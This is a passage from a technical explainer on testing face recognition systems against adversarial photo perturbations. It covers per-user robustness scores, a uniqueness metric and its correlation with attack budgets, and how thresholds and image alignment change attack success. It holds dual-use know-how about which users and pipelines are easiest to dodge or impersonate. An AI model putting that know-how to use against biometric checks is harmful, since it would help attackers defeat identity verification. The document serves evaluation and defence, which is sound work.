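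In newer work on face verification, *FairDeFace* (2025) tested methods that disguise a face, including pixelation and replacement with a generated face. On one of its datasets, it found bias against Asian men and women for all but one method. These methods make large changes with no perturbation budget, so the results don't measure LPBs either.

In any task, a group average can hide individuals just as a system average can. Group B has the same mean as group A, but that does not make its two weakest members any more robust. Even in a robust group, an individual may still be vulnerable.

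### Equal error rates don't bring equal robustness

Trying to fix such differences by making the system equally accurate for every group can make it easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen with classifiers.

Their simplest example has two equally large groups and a single score for each person. One group's scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The classifier separates the groups with a cutoff. According to their formulas, a cutoff of 0.79 makes the fewest errors, misclassifying 3.6% of the narrow group and 48.4% of the wide one. Moving it to −0.67 makes both error rates 36.9%.

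But −0.67 is close to where most of the narrow group's scores are. The share of that group that the classifier gets right by a margin of less than 0.5 rises from 6% to 20%, while the wide group's share hardly changes. Equalising the errors has therefore left many more people within reach of a small attack, nearly all of them in the narrow group. A report on error rates alone would show only the improvement in fairness.

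Tran and colleagues also found the effect in neural networks, including age classifiers on UTKFace. The effect isn't inevitable, and they propose a training method with a better trade-off. Nanda and colleagues reduced robustness bias by adding a penalty for it during training. Because RB is an absolute difference, training can also lower the penalty by making the stronger group less robust, so a tester should check that the weaker group's curve has improved.

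### How recent evaluations report robustness

Garofalo and colleagues proposed the LPB partly because face authentication lacked measures of robustness for individual users. Most later evaluations still report results for whole systems.

Zhang and Sun (2025) introduced RobFace, a fixed collection of altered face pairs, in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*. It covers small pixel changes under several norms and budgets, as well as glasses, masks, pose, lighting and ageing. The tester runs the system once on each pair and reports the share of correct answers for each kind of change. For example, the 2,334 pairs for glasses covering up to 5% of the image produce a single percentage.

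RobFace tests every system with the same altered photos instead of searching for a new attack on each one, which makes it over 200 times faster than the methods it replaces. Zhang and Sun generated the photos in advance and selected a combination whose scores correlated well with those of slower tests across many systems. A tester could group the results by person, but because the photos were selected to compare systems, the few pairs showing one person may not measure that person's robustness. A fixed photo also shows only whether a change of one size fools the system, not the smallest change that would.

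Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, describe a competition held at a major biometrics conference. In the part that tested recognition systems under attack, the final score was

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate)

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The winner had an EER of 25.93% under attack and an attack success rate of 30.84%, for a score of 0.5123. A system with an EER of 20% and an attack success rate of 36% would score 0.512, and so would one with an EER of 36% and an attack success rate of 20%, although an operator might strongly prefer one of them.

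The organisers broke the results down by attack. The winner scored 0.90 against one impersonation attack but 0.14 against a dodging attack that altered the most significant bits of the pixel values. The team that came last overall had the best score against a grid of black lines drawn over the face. The private test set had 11,000 genuine pairs and 44,000 dodging attacks, so a breakdown by person might also have been possible, but the published results don't include one.

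Even evaluations described as fine-grained tend to break results down by attack rather than by user. *FACESEC*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues, varies the kind of perturbation and the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability.

One exception is *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025), which mapped the parts of the face that contribute most to recognition for each of 1,000 people on nine networks. Such maps could help someone decide where to alter a photo, but they don't measure how large the change must be.

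### Why testers still need aggregates

One reason to keep reporting system-wide measures is that they are much more stable than measures for individual users. If an attack succeeds on 20% of 3,000 independent pairs, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points. For one user with four photos and the same underlying rate, it is 20 points. A list of the ten weakest users in a large system will therefore include some who rank low only because of which photos were tested, and a tester should retest them with new photos before acting on the list.

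Aggregates also take less computation. Measuring a success rate at one budget takes one run per pair, while the binary search on the traveller's photo took 12. This matters most to a developer who has to test every new version of a network. A user-level test also needs several photos of each person, which many public datasets don't have.

A buyer choosing between two networks needs results from the same attack on the same photos. Two companies' lists of fragile customers can't be compared, and a service that hasn't launched has no customers to test. A success-rate curve on a shared test set is the right measure for these decisions.

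### A report with both kinds of measure

A tester who has run the binary search can produce both system-wide and user-level measures from the same data. The system-wide part of the report would give the error rates on unaltered photos, the full success-rate curve, and the settings needed to interpret the curve: the attack, norm, pixel scale, threshold and choice of reference photo. The user-level part would give each person's mean and lowest LPB, the number of photos used to calculate them, and the average distance of those photos from the reference photo.

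For System B, suppose the tester adds more photos and the two weakest users still have a mean LPB of 0.2. With ArcFace's threshold of 1.432, their entries might look like this:

| | Mean LPB | Lowest LPB | Photos | Mean distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.80 |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 1.31 |
| Typical user | 1.0 | 0.7 | 8 | 0.80 |

The operator can use the last column to choose which remedy to try. By the first-order estimate, a typical user's photos would also have an LPB of about 0.2 at User 2's distance, so a better reference photo might be enough for User 2. User 1's distance is normal, so the weakness comes from the network's sensitivity, and the operator may have to add another check for that person.

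The operator could publish the system-wide results but should keep the user-level results confidential. Nanda and colleagues point out that knowing which users are more susceptible can help attackers as well as defenders. A table of named users and their LPBs would show an attacker whom to try first.

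## Whether distinctive faces need larger perturbations

A user-level test takes many attack runs per person, so testers would benefit from knowing in advance whose photos are likely to be fragile. Garofalo and colleagues proposed predicting this from a score for how distinctive a user's face is to a network. They found that users with higher scores tended to need larger perturbations, as measured by LPB. The correlation is probably real, but the score depends mostly on how alike a person's own photos are, and hardly at all on how different the person looks from everyone else.

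### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

The comparison builds on an old idea from voice recognition. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, sorted speakers by the errors they cause:

| Category | Behaviour | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | The system recognises them normally | Few |
| Goats | The system often fails to recognise them | False rejections |
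| Lambs | Other people easily pass as them | False acceptances |
| Wolves | They easily pass as other people | False acceptances |

At the airport gate, a goat is a traveller whose own photos are unusually far apart, and a lamb is a traveller whose reference photo is unusually close to strangers' photos.

In Doddington and colleagues' data, the most goat-like quarter of speakers caused 75% of the false rejections. This figure comes from only 39 women and probably from a handful of errors, since the data had 535 genuine trials and the false rejection rate was 1%. The differences between speakers were statistically significant for goats, lambs and wolves, but Doddington and colleagues thought distinct classes were unlikely and a continuum was more plausible. They also warned that the cause might be the phone rather than the speaker, since some people may have used a worse type. Similarly, a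 person may be a goat for a face recognition system only because their two photos were taken ten years apart.

### Measuring uniqueness

The poster's score comes from *How Unique Is a Face*, by Balazia, Happy and colleagues (2021). They call a person unique if the distances among the person's own photos are well separated from the distances to other people's photos. To measure the separation, they start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

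Σ P_G(d) × log(P_G(d) / P_I(d))

where P_G(d) and P_I(d) are the probabilities of a distance d for genuine and impostor pairs, and the sum runs over all distances. Most people have too few photos for anyone to estimate these probabilities, so Balazia and colleagues use an approximation that needs only average distances. In the poster's version, a person with n photos has uniqueness

U = (1/n) × Σ log(m(g, I) / m(g, G))

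The sum runs over the embeddings g of the person's photos, m(g, G) is the mean distance from g to the person's other photos, and m(g, I) is the mean distance from g to an equally large set of other people's photos. Both means use ordinary distances, which are the square roots of the D used for verification.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so U splits into a between-person part and a within-person part:

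InterU = (1/n) × Σ log m(g, I)

IntraU = −(1/n) × Σ log m(g, G)

U = InterU + IntraU

Suppose the traveller has three photos. The first two are 0.9 apart (a D of about 0.8), the first and third are 0.8 apart, and the second and third are 1.0 apart. With made-up distances to strangers, the calculation is:

| Photo | Mean distance to own photos | Mean distance to strangers | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
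| First | 0.85 | 1.42 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.95 | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.43 |

The last column averages U = 0.45, of which InterU contributes 0.34 and IntraU 0.11. Since e^0.45 is about 1.6, strangers' photos are typically 1.6 times as far from the traveller's photos as the traveller's photos are from each other.

Balazia and colleagues average this quantity over a dataset and then map it to the range from 0 to 1. Garofalo and colleagues skip the second step, which doesn't affect how users rank.

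### What the score leaves out

The between-person part of uniqueness barely varies, even though "unique" suggests a face unlike anyone else's. Across the poster's six networks, the average InterU ranges from 3.465 to 3.467, while the average IntraU ranges from −3.029 to −2.735.

Those InterU values are too high for embeddings of length one, which can be at most 2 apart and so can't have an InterU above 0.69. They fit embeddings of 512 numbers scaled to length √512. Two such vectors at right angles are 32 apart, and log 32 is 3.466. So on all six networks, the average stranger's embedding is probably almost exactly at right angles to the user's. The scaling cancels in U because it multiplies both distances by the same factor.

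Averaging over strangers also hides lookalikes. If 99 strangers are 1.41 from a user and an identical twin is 0.80 away, the mean distance is 1.404, and U falls by only 0.004. Balazia and colleagues recognised this limitation and proposed a second version that uses only the most similar other person. On photos from a twins festival, the divergence in that version fell to about zero. Garofalo and colleagues used the original version, so a person in their experiment can score as highly unique despite having a near-double in the dataset.

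### The experiment

Garofalo and colleagues used FGSM and BIM, each under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, to run white-box dodging attacks on six undefended networks with photos from LFW. They computed the uniqueness scores from one subset of LFW and the LPBs from a smaller selection of that subset.

To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's τ, which depends only on how users rank. Take every possible pair of users. A pair is concordant if the user with the higher U also has the higher LPB, and discordant if the order is reversed. Then

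τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

For example, suppose five users, listed from lowest to highest U, have LPBs of 1.2, 1.1, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.6. Of the ten pairs, seven are concordant and three are discordant, so τ is 0.40. If there are no ties, the share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.40 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order by U and by LPB, compared with 50% for unrelated scores.

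The table gives the range of τ over the four combinations of attack and norm.

| Network | TAR at 0.05% FAR | Mean U | τ for U | τ for IntraU | τ for InterU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTransformer | 99.73% | 0.527 | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.02 |
| FaceTransformer, overlapping patches | 99.60% | 0.535 | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.46 | −0.26 to −0.08 |
| MobileFace | 98.20% | 0.437 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.46 | −0.19 to −0.08 |
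| Inception-ResNet, softmax loss | 98.17% | 0.680 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Inception-ResNet, CosFace loss | 99.17% | 0.512 | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.49 | −0.17 to −0.09 |
| FaceNet | 85.80% | 0.730 | 0.37 to 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.45 | −0.20 to −0.14 |

τ for U ranges from 0.34 to 0.49. Replacing U with its within-person part changes τ by at most 0.02 in each of the 24 tests. The between-person part has a τ between −0.26 and 0.07. Being far from other people therefore didn't make users harder to attack, and on some networks it may have made them slightly easier to attack. This is not surprising for dodging, where the attacker only has to get away from one person's reference photo, wherever other people are.

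The result doesn't seem to depend on using a weak attack. Average τ is higher for FGSM than for BIM under ℓ∞ (0.45 against 0.39), but lower under ℓ2 (0.40 against 0.43).

Garofalo and colleagues call the correlation moderate to strong. If both scores are roughly bell-shaped, a τ of 0.40 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.59, so U accounts for about 35% of the variance in LPB. If a tester picked the 10% of users with the lowest U, only about four in ten of them would also be among the 10% with the lowest LPB.

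### How many users?

The poster doesn't give the number of users in the two subsets or the photo pairs used in the attacks. A uniqueness score needs at least two photos of a person, and Balazia and colleagues counted 1,680 such people in LFW. The LPB sample was probably much smaller, judging by the significance tests.

If two scores are unrelated and have no ties, the standard error of τ for n users is

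√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

Garofalo and colleagues report that most of the 24 correlations with InterU were not significant at the 5% level, but that those of −0.26 were. Even a τ of 0.14 in size was therefore not significant, which implies fewer than about 100 users. For −0.26 to be significant, they needed at least about 30. This estimate assumes that every network was tested on the same users.

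With 60 users, the 95% confidence interval around a τ of 0.40 would run from about 0.25 to 0.53, so the differences between networks in the table may be due to chance. The positive correlation is almost certainly not due to chance, since even with 30 users, a τ of 0.34 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a longer version of the poster as of December 2026. The lead author Giuseppe Garofalo's profile on researchportal.be lists nine publications up to 2023, none of which extends it. The closest later work may be *Protego* (2025), a tool for protecting photos from face search, which was evaluated for consistency across users. But that evaluation measured how many of a person's photos a search still finds, not the smallest change that would have hidden them.

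### Why FaceNet scores highest on uniqueness

FaceNet has the highest average U of the six networks and by far the lowest TAR. Garofalo and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that U contains information about the distances "beyond the average case". The formula suggests the opposite, because U is calculated from average distances, whereas the TAR at a strict FAR depends on extreme ones.

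At a FAR of 0.05% on LFW, the one or two closest impostor pairs determine the threshold. On average, FaceNet places strangers as far apart as the other networks do, and genuine pairs closer together. But if a few strangers are very close, a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejects many genuine pairs. Those few strangers would barely change U, for the same reason that a twin barely changes it. A high average U is therefore not evidence that a network is accurate.

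### Do the same people rank as unique on every network?

Garofalo and colleagues also compared which users each network ranked as most and least unique. The lists overlapped more than random lists would, especially for networks with similar architectures. But random overlap is easy to exceed. If six networks each picked half of the users at random, only about 3% of each network's picks would be on all six lists.

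Because every network was given the same photos, the overlap may reflect the photos rather than inherently distinctive faces. Any decent network will produce more closely clustered embeddings for someone photographed four times at one press conference than for someone photographed over 20 years in varying light. To separate the effect of the face from that of the photos, a tester would have to compare rankings from two independent sets of photos of the same people.

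Garofalo and colleagues interpret their results using Doddington's categories. They identify goats with users whose IntraU is particularly low, and conclude that goats are especially easy to attack. In their account, sheep, lambs and wolves can all include users who are more robust than average.

### The built-in part of the correlation

If the attack uses another photo of the user as the reference, part of this result follows from the definitions. The first-order estimate of a photo's LPB is the gap between its starting distance and the threshold, divided by its sensitivity. When a person's photos are close together, the starting distance is small, which widens the gap, and the same closeness raises IntraU.

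Here are two invented users whose photos are equally sensitive, with ArcFace's threshold of 1.432 and strangers at a distance of 1.41:

| | Similar photos | Varied photos |
|---|---|---|
| D between the user's photos | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Room below the threshold | 0.832 | 0.432 |
| Sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Estimated LPB | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| U | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The user with the higher U has almost twice the LPB, although a small change moves both users' embeddings equally far. These differences are about as large as those in the poster's plot for FaceTransformer with overlapping patches, where the U axis runs from about 0.4 to 0.7 and the LPB axis from 1 to 2. Starting distance alone could produce a trend of that size.

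It can't be the only influence, though. If all photos were equally sensitive, users would rank almost identically on both scores, and τ would be close to 1. The observed values are far enough below 1 that differences in sensitivity could also contribute, as could chance in which photos LFW includes and attacks that overestimate some users' LPBs more than others'.

The conclusion about goats has the same problem. A goat's genuine pairs are by definition close to the threshold or already past it, and those past it have an LPB of zero. It is unclear from the poster whether the averages include these pairs. If they do, goats have low LPBs partly because the system fails to recognise them even without a perturbation.

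If the reference is the clean version of the attacked photo, as in the poster's equations, none of this applies, because every photo starts at a distance of zero and must move the same distance for the attack to succeed. A correlation with U would then mean that people whose photos cluster closely also have photos that are harder to perturb, which would be a much more interesting finding. The interpretation therefore depends on which of the two experiments Garofalo and colleagues ran, and the poster leaves that unclear.

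### Controls that would settle it

The most important control is the starting distance. A tester can record the room for each user and compute a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly U and LPB are related apart from their shared link to room. With subscripts U, L and R for uniqueness, LPB and room, Kendall's version is

τ_UL·R = (τ_UL − τ_UR × τ_LR) / √((1 − τ_UR²)(1 − τ_LR²))

Suppose τ is 0.40 between U and LPB, 0.80 between U and room, and 0.50 between LPB and room. The numerator of the partial correlation between U and LPB, controlling for room, is 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. A more direct test is to calculate the gradient at each photo and check whether users with high U have lower sensitivity. This can be done with one backward pass per photo, without running an attack.

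Image quality is a concern with either kind of reference photo. *FaceQAN* (Babnik, Peer and Štruc, 2022) measures photo quality by sensitivity to attack. It adds slight random noise to ten copies of a photo, runs five steps of BIM on each, and compares the results with the clean original. The whole attack changes pixel values by only about 0.13 on the 0-to-255 scale. A photo scores well if its embedding barely moves and if its mirror image has a similar embedding, which tends to indicate a frontal pose.

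FaceQAN's quality scores, which are based on an adversarial attack, were among the best of eight methods at picking out the photos that cause false rejections, in tests with three networks and four datasets. A blurred or badly posed photo is therefore likely to be both far from the person's other photos and easy to perturb. Photo quality alone could produce a correlation between U and LPB, even when every photo starts at a distance of zero. Controlling for quality with an attack-based measure such as FaceQAN would also remove some of the sensitivity that the tester wants to study, so blur, resolution and head pose would be safer controls.

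Balazia and colleagues found that resolution alone hardly affected uniqueness. When they shrank every LFW photo from 224 to 36 pixels across and enlarged it again, the dataset's score on one network fell from 0.5637 to 0.5603. However, they degraded all the photos equally, so this test doesn't cover a person with one sharp photo and one blurred one. That mismatch may push the two embeddings apart.

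When a user has few photos, chance can affect both scores at once. With two photos, IntraU depends on a single distance. If the attack uses one of those photos as the reference for the other, the LPB starts from that same distance, so one odd picture lowers both scores. The 1,680 people in LFW with at least two photos have 5.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 16.3, so a few people have many photos and most have very few. To avoid this, a tester can compute U from half of each person's photos and the LPB from the other half, using the same number of photos for everyone.

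### Distinctive faces and impersonation

A face that is far from other people's should be harder to impersonate, because the attacker starts from an impostor pair and has to close the gap. This idea predates the poster. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, altered photos of 12 celebrities to match each of about 2,620 other people. They measured how similar each altered photo looked to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

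At a threshold with a FAR of 0.1%, all six celebrities from outside the network's training set could impersonate every target, but the quality of their altered photos varied. When the system used cosine distance, quality averaged 0.996 for Ewan McGregor and Halle Berry and 0.989 for Naomi Watts. Hugh Laurie's altered photos were among the worst overall. Rozsa and colleagues attributed this to his "unique and very characteristic face", and suggested that McGregor and Berry were wolves.

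The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because they didn't measure how distinctive any of the faces were, and they chose the 12 people by hand, with one photo of each. Garofalo and colleagues planned to extend their own experiment to impersonation. InterU would be a poor predictor there, since the distance to a particular target can differ greatly from the average distance to strangers.

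### Cheap substitutes for the LPB

A correlation that follows partly from the definitions can still be useful. If ordinary matching distances predict LPBs well, a tester can find fragile photos without attacking every one. The best evidence that a similar approach can work comes from image classifiers.

Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if its output margin ranks images in the same order as their true minimum perturbations. The output margin is the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes, and takes one forward pass to compute. They proved that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some cutoff on the output margin perfectly separates the vulnerable images from the robust ones.

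One study tested whether a classifier's output margin ranks images in the same order as their minimum adversarial perturbation. It used 32 adversarially trained classifiers and estimated the minimum ℓ∞ perturbation for 10,000 images with the attack FAB. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was between 0.68 and about 0.86 for 30 of the classifiers, and 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. At the highest value, the output margin ranks 93% of pairs of images correctly.

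To catch 95% of the images that an attack can change with a budget of 8/255, a tester needs a cutoff that wrongly flags 12% of the robust images on one of the best classifiers. On each of the two weak classifiers, the cutoff wrongly flags more than 80% of the robust images, so the tester can rule out few images.

### Why the output margin sometimes fails

An output margin is like the room in the first-order estimate. It ranks images well by robustness only if sensitivity varies little between images. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) has a related theorem in which the guaranteed radius around an image depends on the margin divided by a local Lipschitz constant.

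We can estimate how much variation is tolerable. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log LPB ≈ log room − log sensitivity

If the two terms on the right are independent and normally distributed, a τ of 0.85 between room and LPB means that the standard deviation of log sensitivity is only about a quarter that of log room. A τ of 0.40 means that it is about 1.4 times that of log room. U is not the same as room, so this is only a rough guide to the poster's result, but it shows how quickly a substitute becomes less useful when sensitivity varies.

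Ngnawé and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They suggest that a classifier is margin-consistent when its feature extractor, the part before the final scores, stretches distances by about the same factor around every image. If it stretches them twice as much around one image as around another, the first image can have a larger output margin and still be easier to attack.

The two classifiers with weak margin consistency were trained with methods designed to increase the minimum perturbation directly. This may have made the stretching uneven, although Ngnawé and colleagues didn't establish the cause. One of the two was among the most robust classifiers in the study, so poor robustness wasn't the reason. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee margin consistency either, because it limits the stretching without making it uniform.

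The weak classifiers still contained some of the information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on 5,000 examples to predict the minimum perturbation from an image's features. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one classifier and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

### Would it work for face verification?

Ngnawé and colleagues' result doesn't automatically apply to face recognition. Most face networks haven't had adversarial training, and verification is a different kind of decision from classification. A classifier has fixed boundaries between known classes, so each image has one output margin. In face verification, the margin is the threshold minus the distance to a reference photo, so it changes with the photo.

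Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that margin consistency may disappear if training continues until all the images of a class have nearly the same features, since small differences between those features indicate the distance to the boundary. Face recognition training is designed to make the features of one person's photos similar. It is unknown how much this matters for people who weren't in the training data, and Ngnawé and colleagues tested their classifiers only on images like those used in training.

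Room is a better candidate than U for a tester who wants a substitute for LPB that takes less computation. It uses the actual reference photo and threshold, and it requires no photos of strangers. To check how closely room tracks LPB, the tester could run the full binary search on a random sample of a few hundred genuine pairs and calculate τ between the two. Ngnawé and colleagues found that 500 images were enough to set a cutoff that gave accurate robustness estimates for a test set of 10,000, provided the classifier was strongly margin-consistent.

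The tester should also calculate τ separately for different groups of users. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation varied considerably between image classes on a weakly margin-consistent classifier. With a substitute that has the same flaw, the tester could find one group's fragile photos and miss another's.

If τ is low, the next step is to estimate each pair's lowest budget by dividing its margin by the size of the gradient. This takes one backward pass per pair, compared with the 240 gradients in the traveller's search. The full search can then be run first on the pairs with low estimates, and on a random sample of the rest to show how many fragile photos the estimate misses.

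## How thresholds, image processing and perturbation type change a user's score

Dividing a pair's margin by the size of its gradient also shows how a user's score depends on the verification threshold θ. For a starting distance D₀, the margin is θ − D₀ for dodging and D₀ − θ for impersonation. If an operator lowers θ, dodging takes a smaller change and impersonation a larger one, even with the same photos and network.

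*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) gives realistic thresholds for a version of ArcFace: 0.76 for a FAR of one in 1,000, 0.69 for one in 10,000 and 0.62 for one in 100,000. These appear to be cosine distances (1 − cosine), which would make them 1.52, 1.38 and 1.24 on the scale of D. The table applies the loosest and strictest thresholds to the traveller, whose two photos are 0.80 apart, and to a stranger whose photo is 1.90 from the traveller's reference photo. Both altered photos have a made-up sensitivity of 0.40 per pixel level.

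| | θ = 1.52 | θ = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging by the traveller | 0.72 / 0.40 = 1.80 | 0.44 / 0.40 = 1.10 |
| Impersonation by the stranger | 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.40 = 1.65 |

The stricter threshold lowers the dodging LPB by 39% and raises the impersonation LPB by 74%.

Changing the threshold can also change which of two users ranks as more robust. Lowering θ by 0.28 reduces each dodging LPB by 0.28 divided by the photo's sensitivity, so people with the least sensitive photos lose the most. Suppose one user's photos are 0.60 apart with a sensitivity of 0.60, and another's are 1.00 apart with a sensitivity of 0.30. Their LPBs are 1.53 and 1.73 at the looser threshold but 1.07 and 0.80 at the stricter one, so the first user becomes the more robust of the two.

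The threshold matters less if the reference is the clean version of the attacked photo. The second-order estimate for an ℓ2 budget is then proportional to √θ, so the same threshold change lowers every score by about 10% and doesn't change the users' ranking.

Parlayıcı and colleagues scored one set of altered photos at several thresholds. With detection and alignment, the momentum version of BIM dodged recognition 14.7% of the time at a FAR of 10%, 20.5% at 5% and 37.2% at 1%.

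### How testers choose the threshold

Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on LFW, which has equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. This treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, which is reasonable for comparing networks but suits few real systems. An operator who is more concerned about impostors fixes the FAR and tolerates the resulting false rejections.

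The choice of threshold greatly changes how many of FaceNet's genuine pairs have an LPB of zero. At the most accurate threshold, FaceNet's accuracy of 99.23% means about 46 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs, so at most 1.5% of genuine pairs can have an LPB of zero. At a FAR of 0.05%, 14.20% do. Garofalo and colleagues report FaceNet's performance at both settings but don't say which threshold their attacks had to cross.

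Studies that fix the FAR also set it at different values. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 5%, and *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used 1%. Both are far too lax for a border gate. An LPB measured at either value would overstate how hard it is to hide a traveller from the gate and how easy it is to impersonate them there.

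### Individual thresholds

Some systems give each user their own threshold. For example, a person whose photos vary a lot gets a looser threshold so that the system rejects them less often. Garofalo and colleagues warn that changing a user's threshold also changes the budgets needed to escape verification, and that designers should take this into account.

If a user's photos are 1.30 apart and the sensitivity is again 0.40, the user's dodging LPB is 0.33 at ArcFace's usual threshold of 1.432. Raising the user's threshold to 1.60 makes dodging harder, with an LPB of 0.75, but it also makes impersonation easier. A stranger at a distance of 1.90 now needs a budget of 0.75 to impersonate the user, instead of 1.17.

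Setting a separate threshold for each user can't make everyone equally robust either. A photo that starts at a distance of 0.80 with a sensitivity of 1.09 has a dodging LPB of 0.58. To raise that to 1.58, the operator would need a threshold of about 2.5. The system would then accept almost anyone as that user, because strangers' embeddings are on average about 2 apart.

If a system has a separate threshold for each user, a tester should compute LPBs at those thresholds to describe the system as people use it. The tester should also compute them at one common threshold to compare users' photos without the effect of the operator's adjustments.

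### Whole photos and aligned crops

Yang and colleagues attack the aligned crop, so their budgets describe changes to the network's input. Someone protecting a photo has to change it before posting, and the recognition system then detects, aligns and shrinks the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 privacy methods published from 2021 to 2026, mostly by reading their released code. Only one, the 2021 tool TIP-IM, both detects and aligns faces when it measures success. The others mostly shrink the whole photo or a rough box around the face.

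With a realistic pipeline, the momentum attack's measured success fell by 56%, while that of the attack that concentrates its changes on the face fell by 7%. On three newer networks that neither attack had used for its calculations, the drops were 90–98% for the momentum attack and 20–69% for the face-focused one.

In a breakdown of why the momentum attack lost roughly 31 percentage points, resampling, the calculation of new pixel values when software resizes a picture, accounted for 26.6 points, and cropping, which removes part of the perturbation, accounted for 4.7. Suppose an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels in a row by 2. Software that reads every second pixel gets +2 each time, or −2 each time if it starts one pixel further along. If it reads halfway between pixels, the changes average to zero. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the sampling positions by half a pixel of the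 shrunken image, the momentum attack's success against one network fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The attack that concentrates on the face lost at most 3.5 points on any network.

Attacks generally work best with the image processing they were computed for, so alignment alone doesn't protect people. TIP-IM computes its changes on aligned crops, and its success rate rose from 17.8% on whole photos to 42.9% with alignment.

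### Thresholds from a different pipeline

Ten of the 13 methods also use the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard networks. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the numbers to code from July 2021, but no paper explains how they were calculated. The thresholds are supposed to give a FAR of 1%. The actual FAR is fairly close on aligned crops, at 0.8% to 2.0%, but rises to 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photos.

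For a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%, the network MobileFace needs a cosine threshold of 0.288 on aligned crops and 0.402 on whole photos. The inherited threshold is 0.302. Whole photos probably need a higher threshold because they share backgrounds and framing, which makes embeddings of different people more alike. Even rough face crops need their own threshold. On three newer networks, the thresholds for aligned crops gave FARs of 2.6% to 8.9% on faces cropped with a simple box.

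A threshold that is too lenient makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold in their reproductions of two published methods, impersonation success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for one and from 31.6% to 14.7% for the other.

The study didn't measure user-level LPBs, but they should have the same bias. MobileFace's inherited threshold is 0.20 higher on the scale of D than the correct threshold for whole photos. For a photo with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a separate reference photo, the first-order estimate would be 0.5 too high for the dodging LPB and 0.5 too low for the impersonation LPB.

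### Success rates and shifts in similarity

The 56% loss applies only to the budget tested, an ℓ∞ change of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table adds the effect of alignment to the results that Parlayıcı and colleagues obtained for the momentum attack at six budgets, in a separate run:

| Budget | Success on whole photos | Change with alignment (percentage points) | Shift in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
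| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | −11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | −20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | −10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 | −0.028 |

The change in success rate varies by a factor of 8.2 across budgets. At a budget of 8, few attacks succeed, so the rate can't fall much. At 32, most photos are so far past the threshold that a small setback to the attack doesn't change the decision. The success rate changes only when photos cross the threshold, which happens mostly at budgets in the middle of the range.

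The last column gives the average of

cosine on the whole photo − cosine after alignment

where each cosine compares the altered photo with its own clean version. A negative value means that the altered photo still resembles the original more closely after alignment. No threshold appears in the formula, so photos count whether or not their decision changes, and the result varies only by a factor of 1.34. It doesn't tell an operator how many decisions will change, though. A shift of 0.04 reverses a decision only if the threshold lies between the two cosines.

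The LPB does need a threshold, but it should avoid the saturation because it reflects how far the success-rate curve shifts along the budget axis. Interpolating between the budgets in the table gives a rough estimate of this shift. With alignment, the budget that succeeds on a quarter of photos rises from about 12 to 14, the median from about 15 to 18, and the budget for 90% from about 24 to 31. These figures are again inferred from success rates over a whole set of photos, and individual users' scores may change by quite different amounts.

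The attack was aimed at whole photos, so the higher budgets don't mean that alignment makes people more robust. When Parlayıcı and colleagues recalculated the attack to account for alignment, it succeeded more often on aligned crops than the original had on whole photos. A tester who wants an LPB for a complete system should include the system's detection, alignment and resizing in every run of the attack. Otherwise the LPB will reflect any mismatch between the attack's image processing and the system's, as well as the user's robustness.

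Shrinking whole photos could also distort comparisons between users. In the study's three photo collections, alignment made faces 1.28, 1.31 and 1.10 times as large as shrinking the whole photo did. If one user posts close-ups and another posts pictures taken across a room, their faces reach the network at different sizes, and their scores will partly reflect how they frame their photos.

A tester who expects the threshold to change can save the largest distance D that the attack reaches at each budget. Anyone can then use these values to estimate the LPB at a new threshold without running another attack.

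### Changing the face detector

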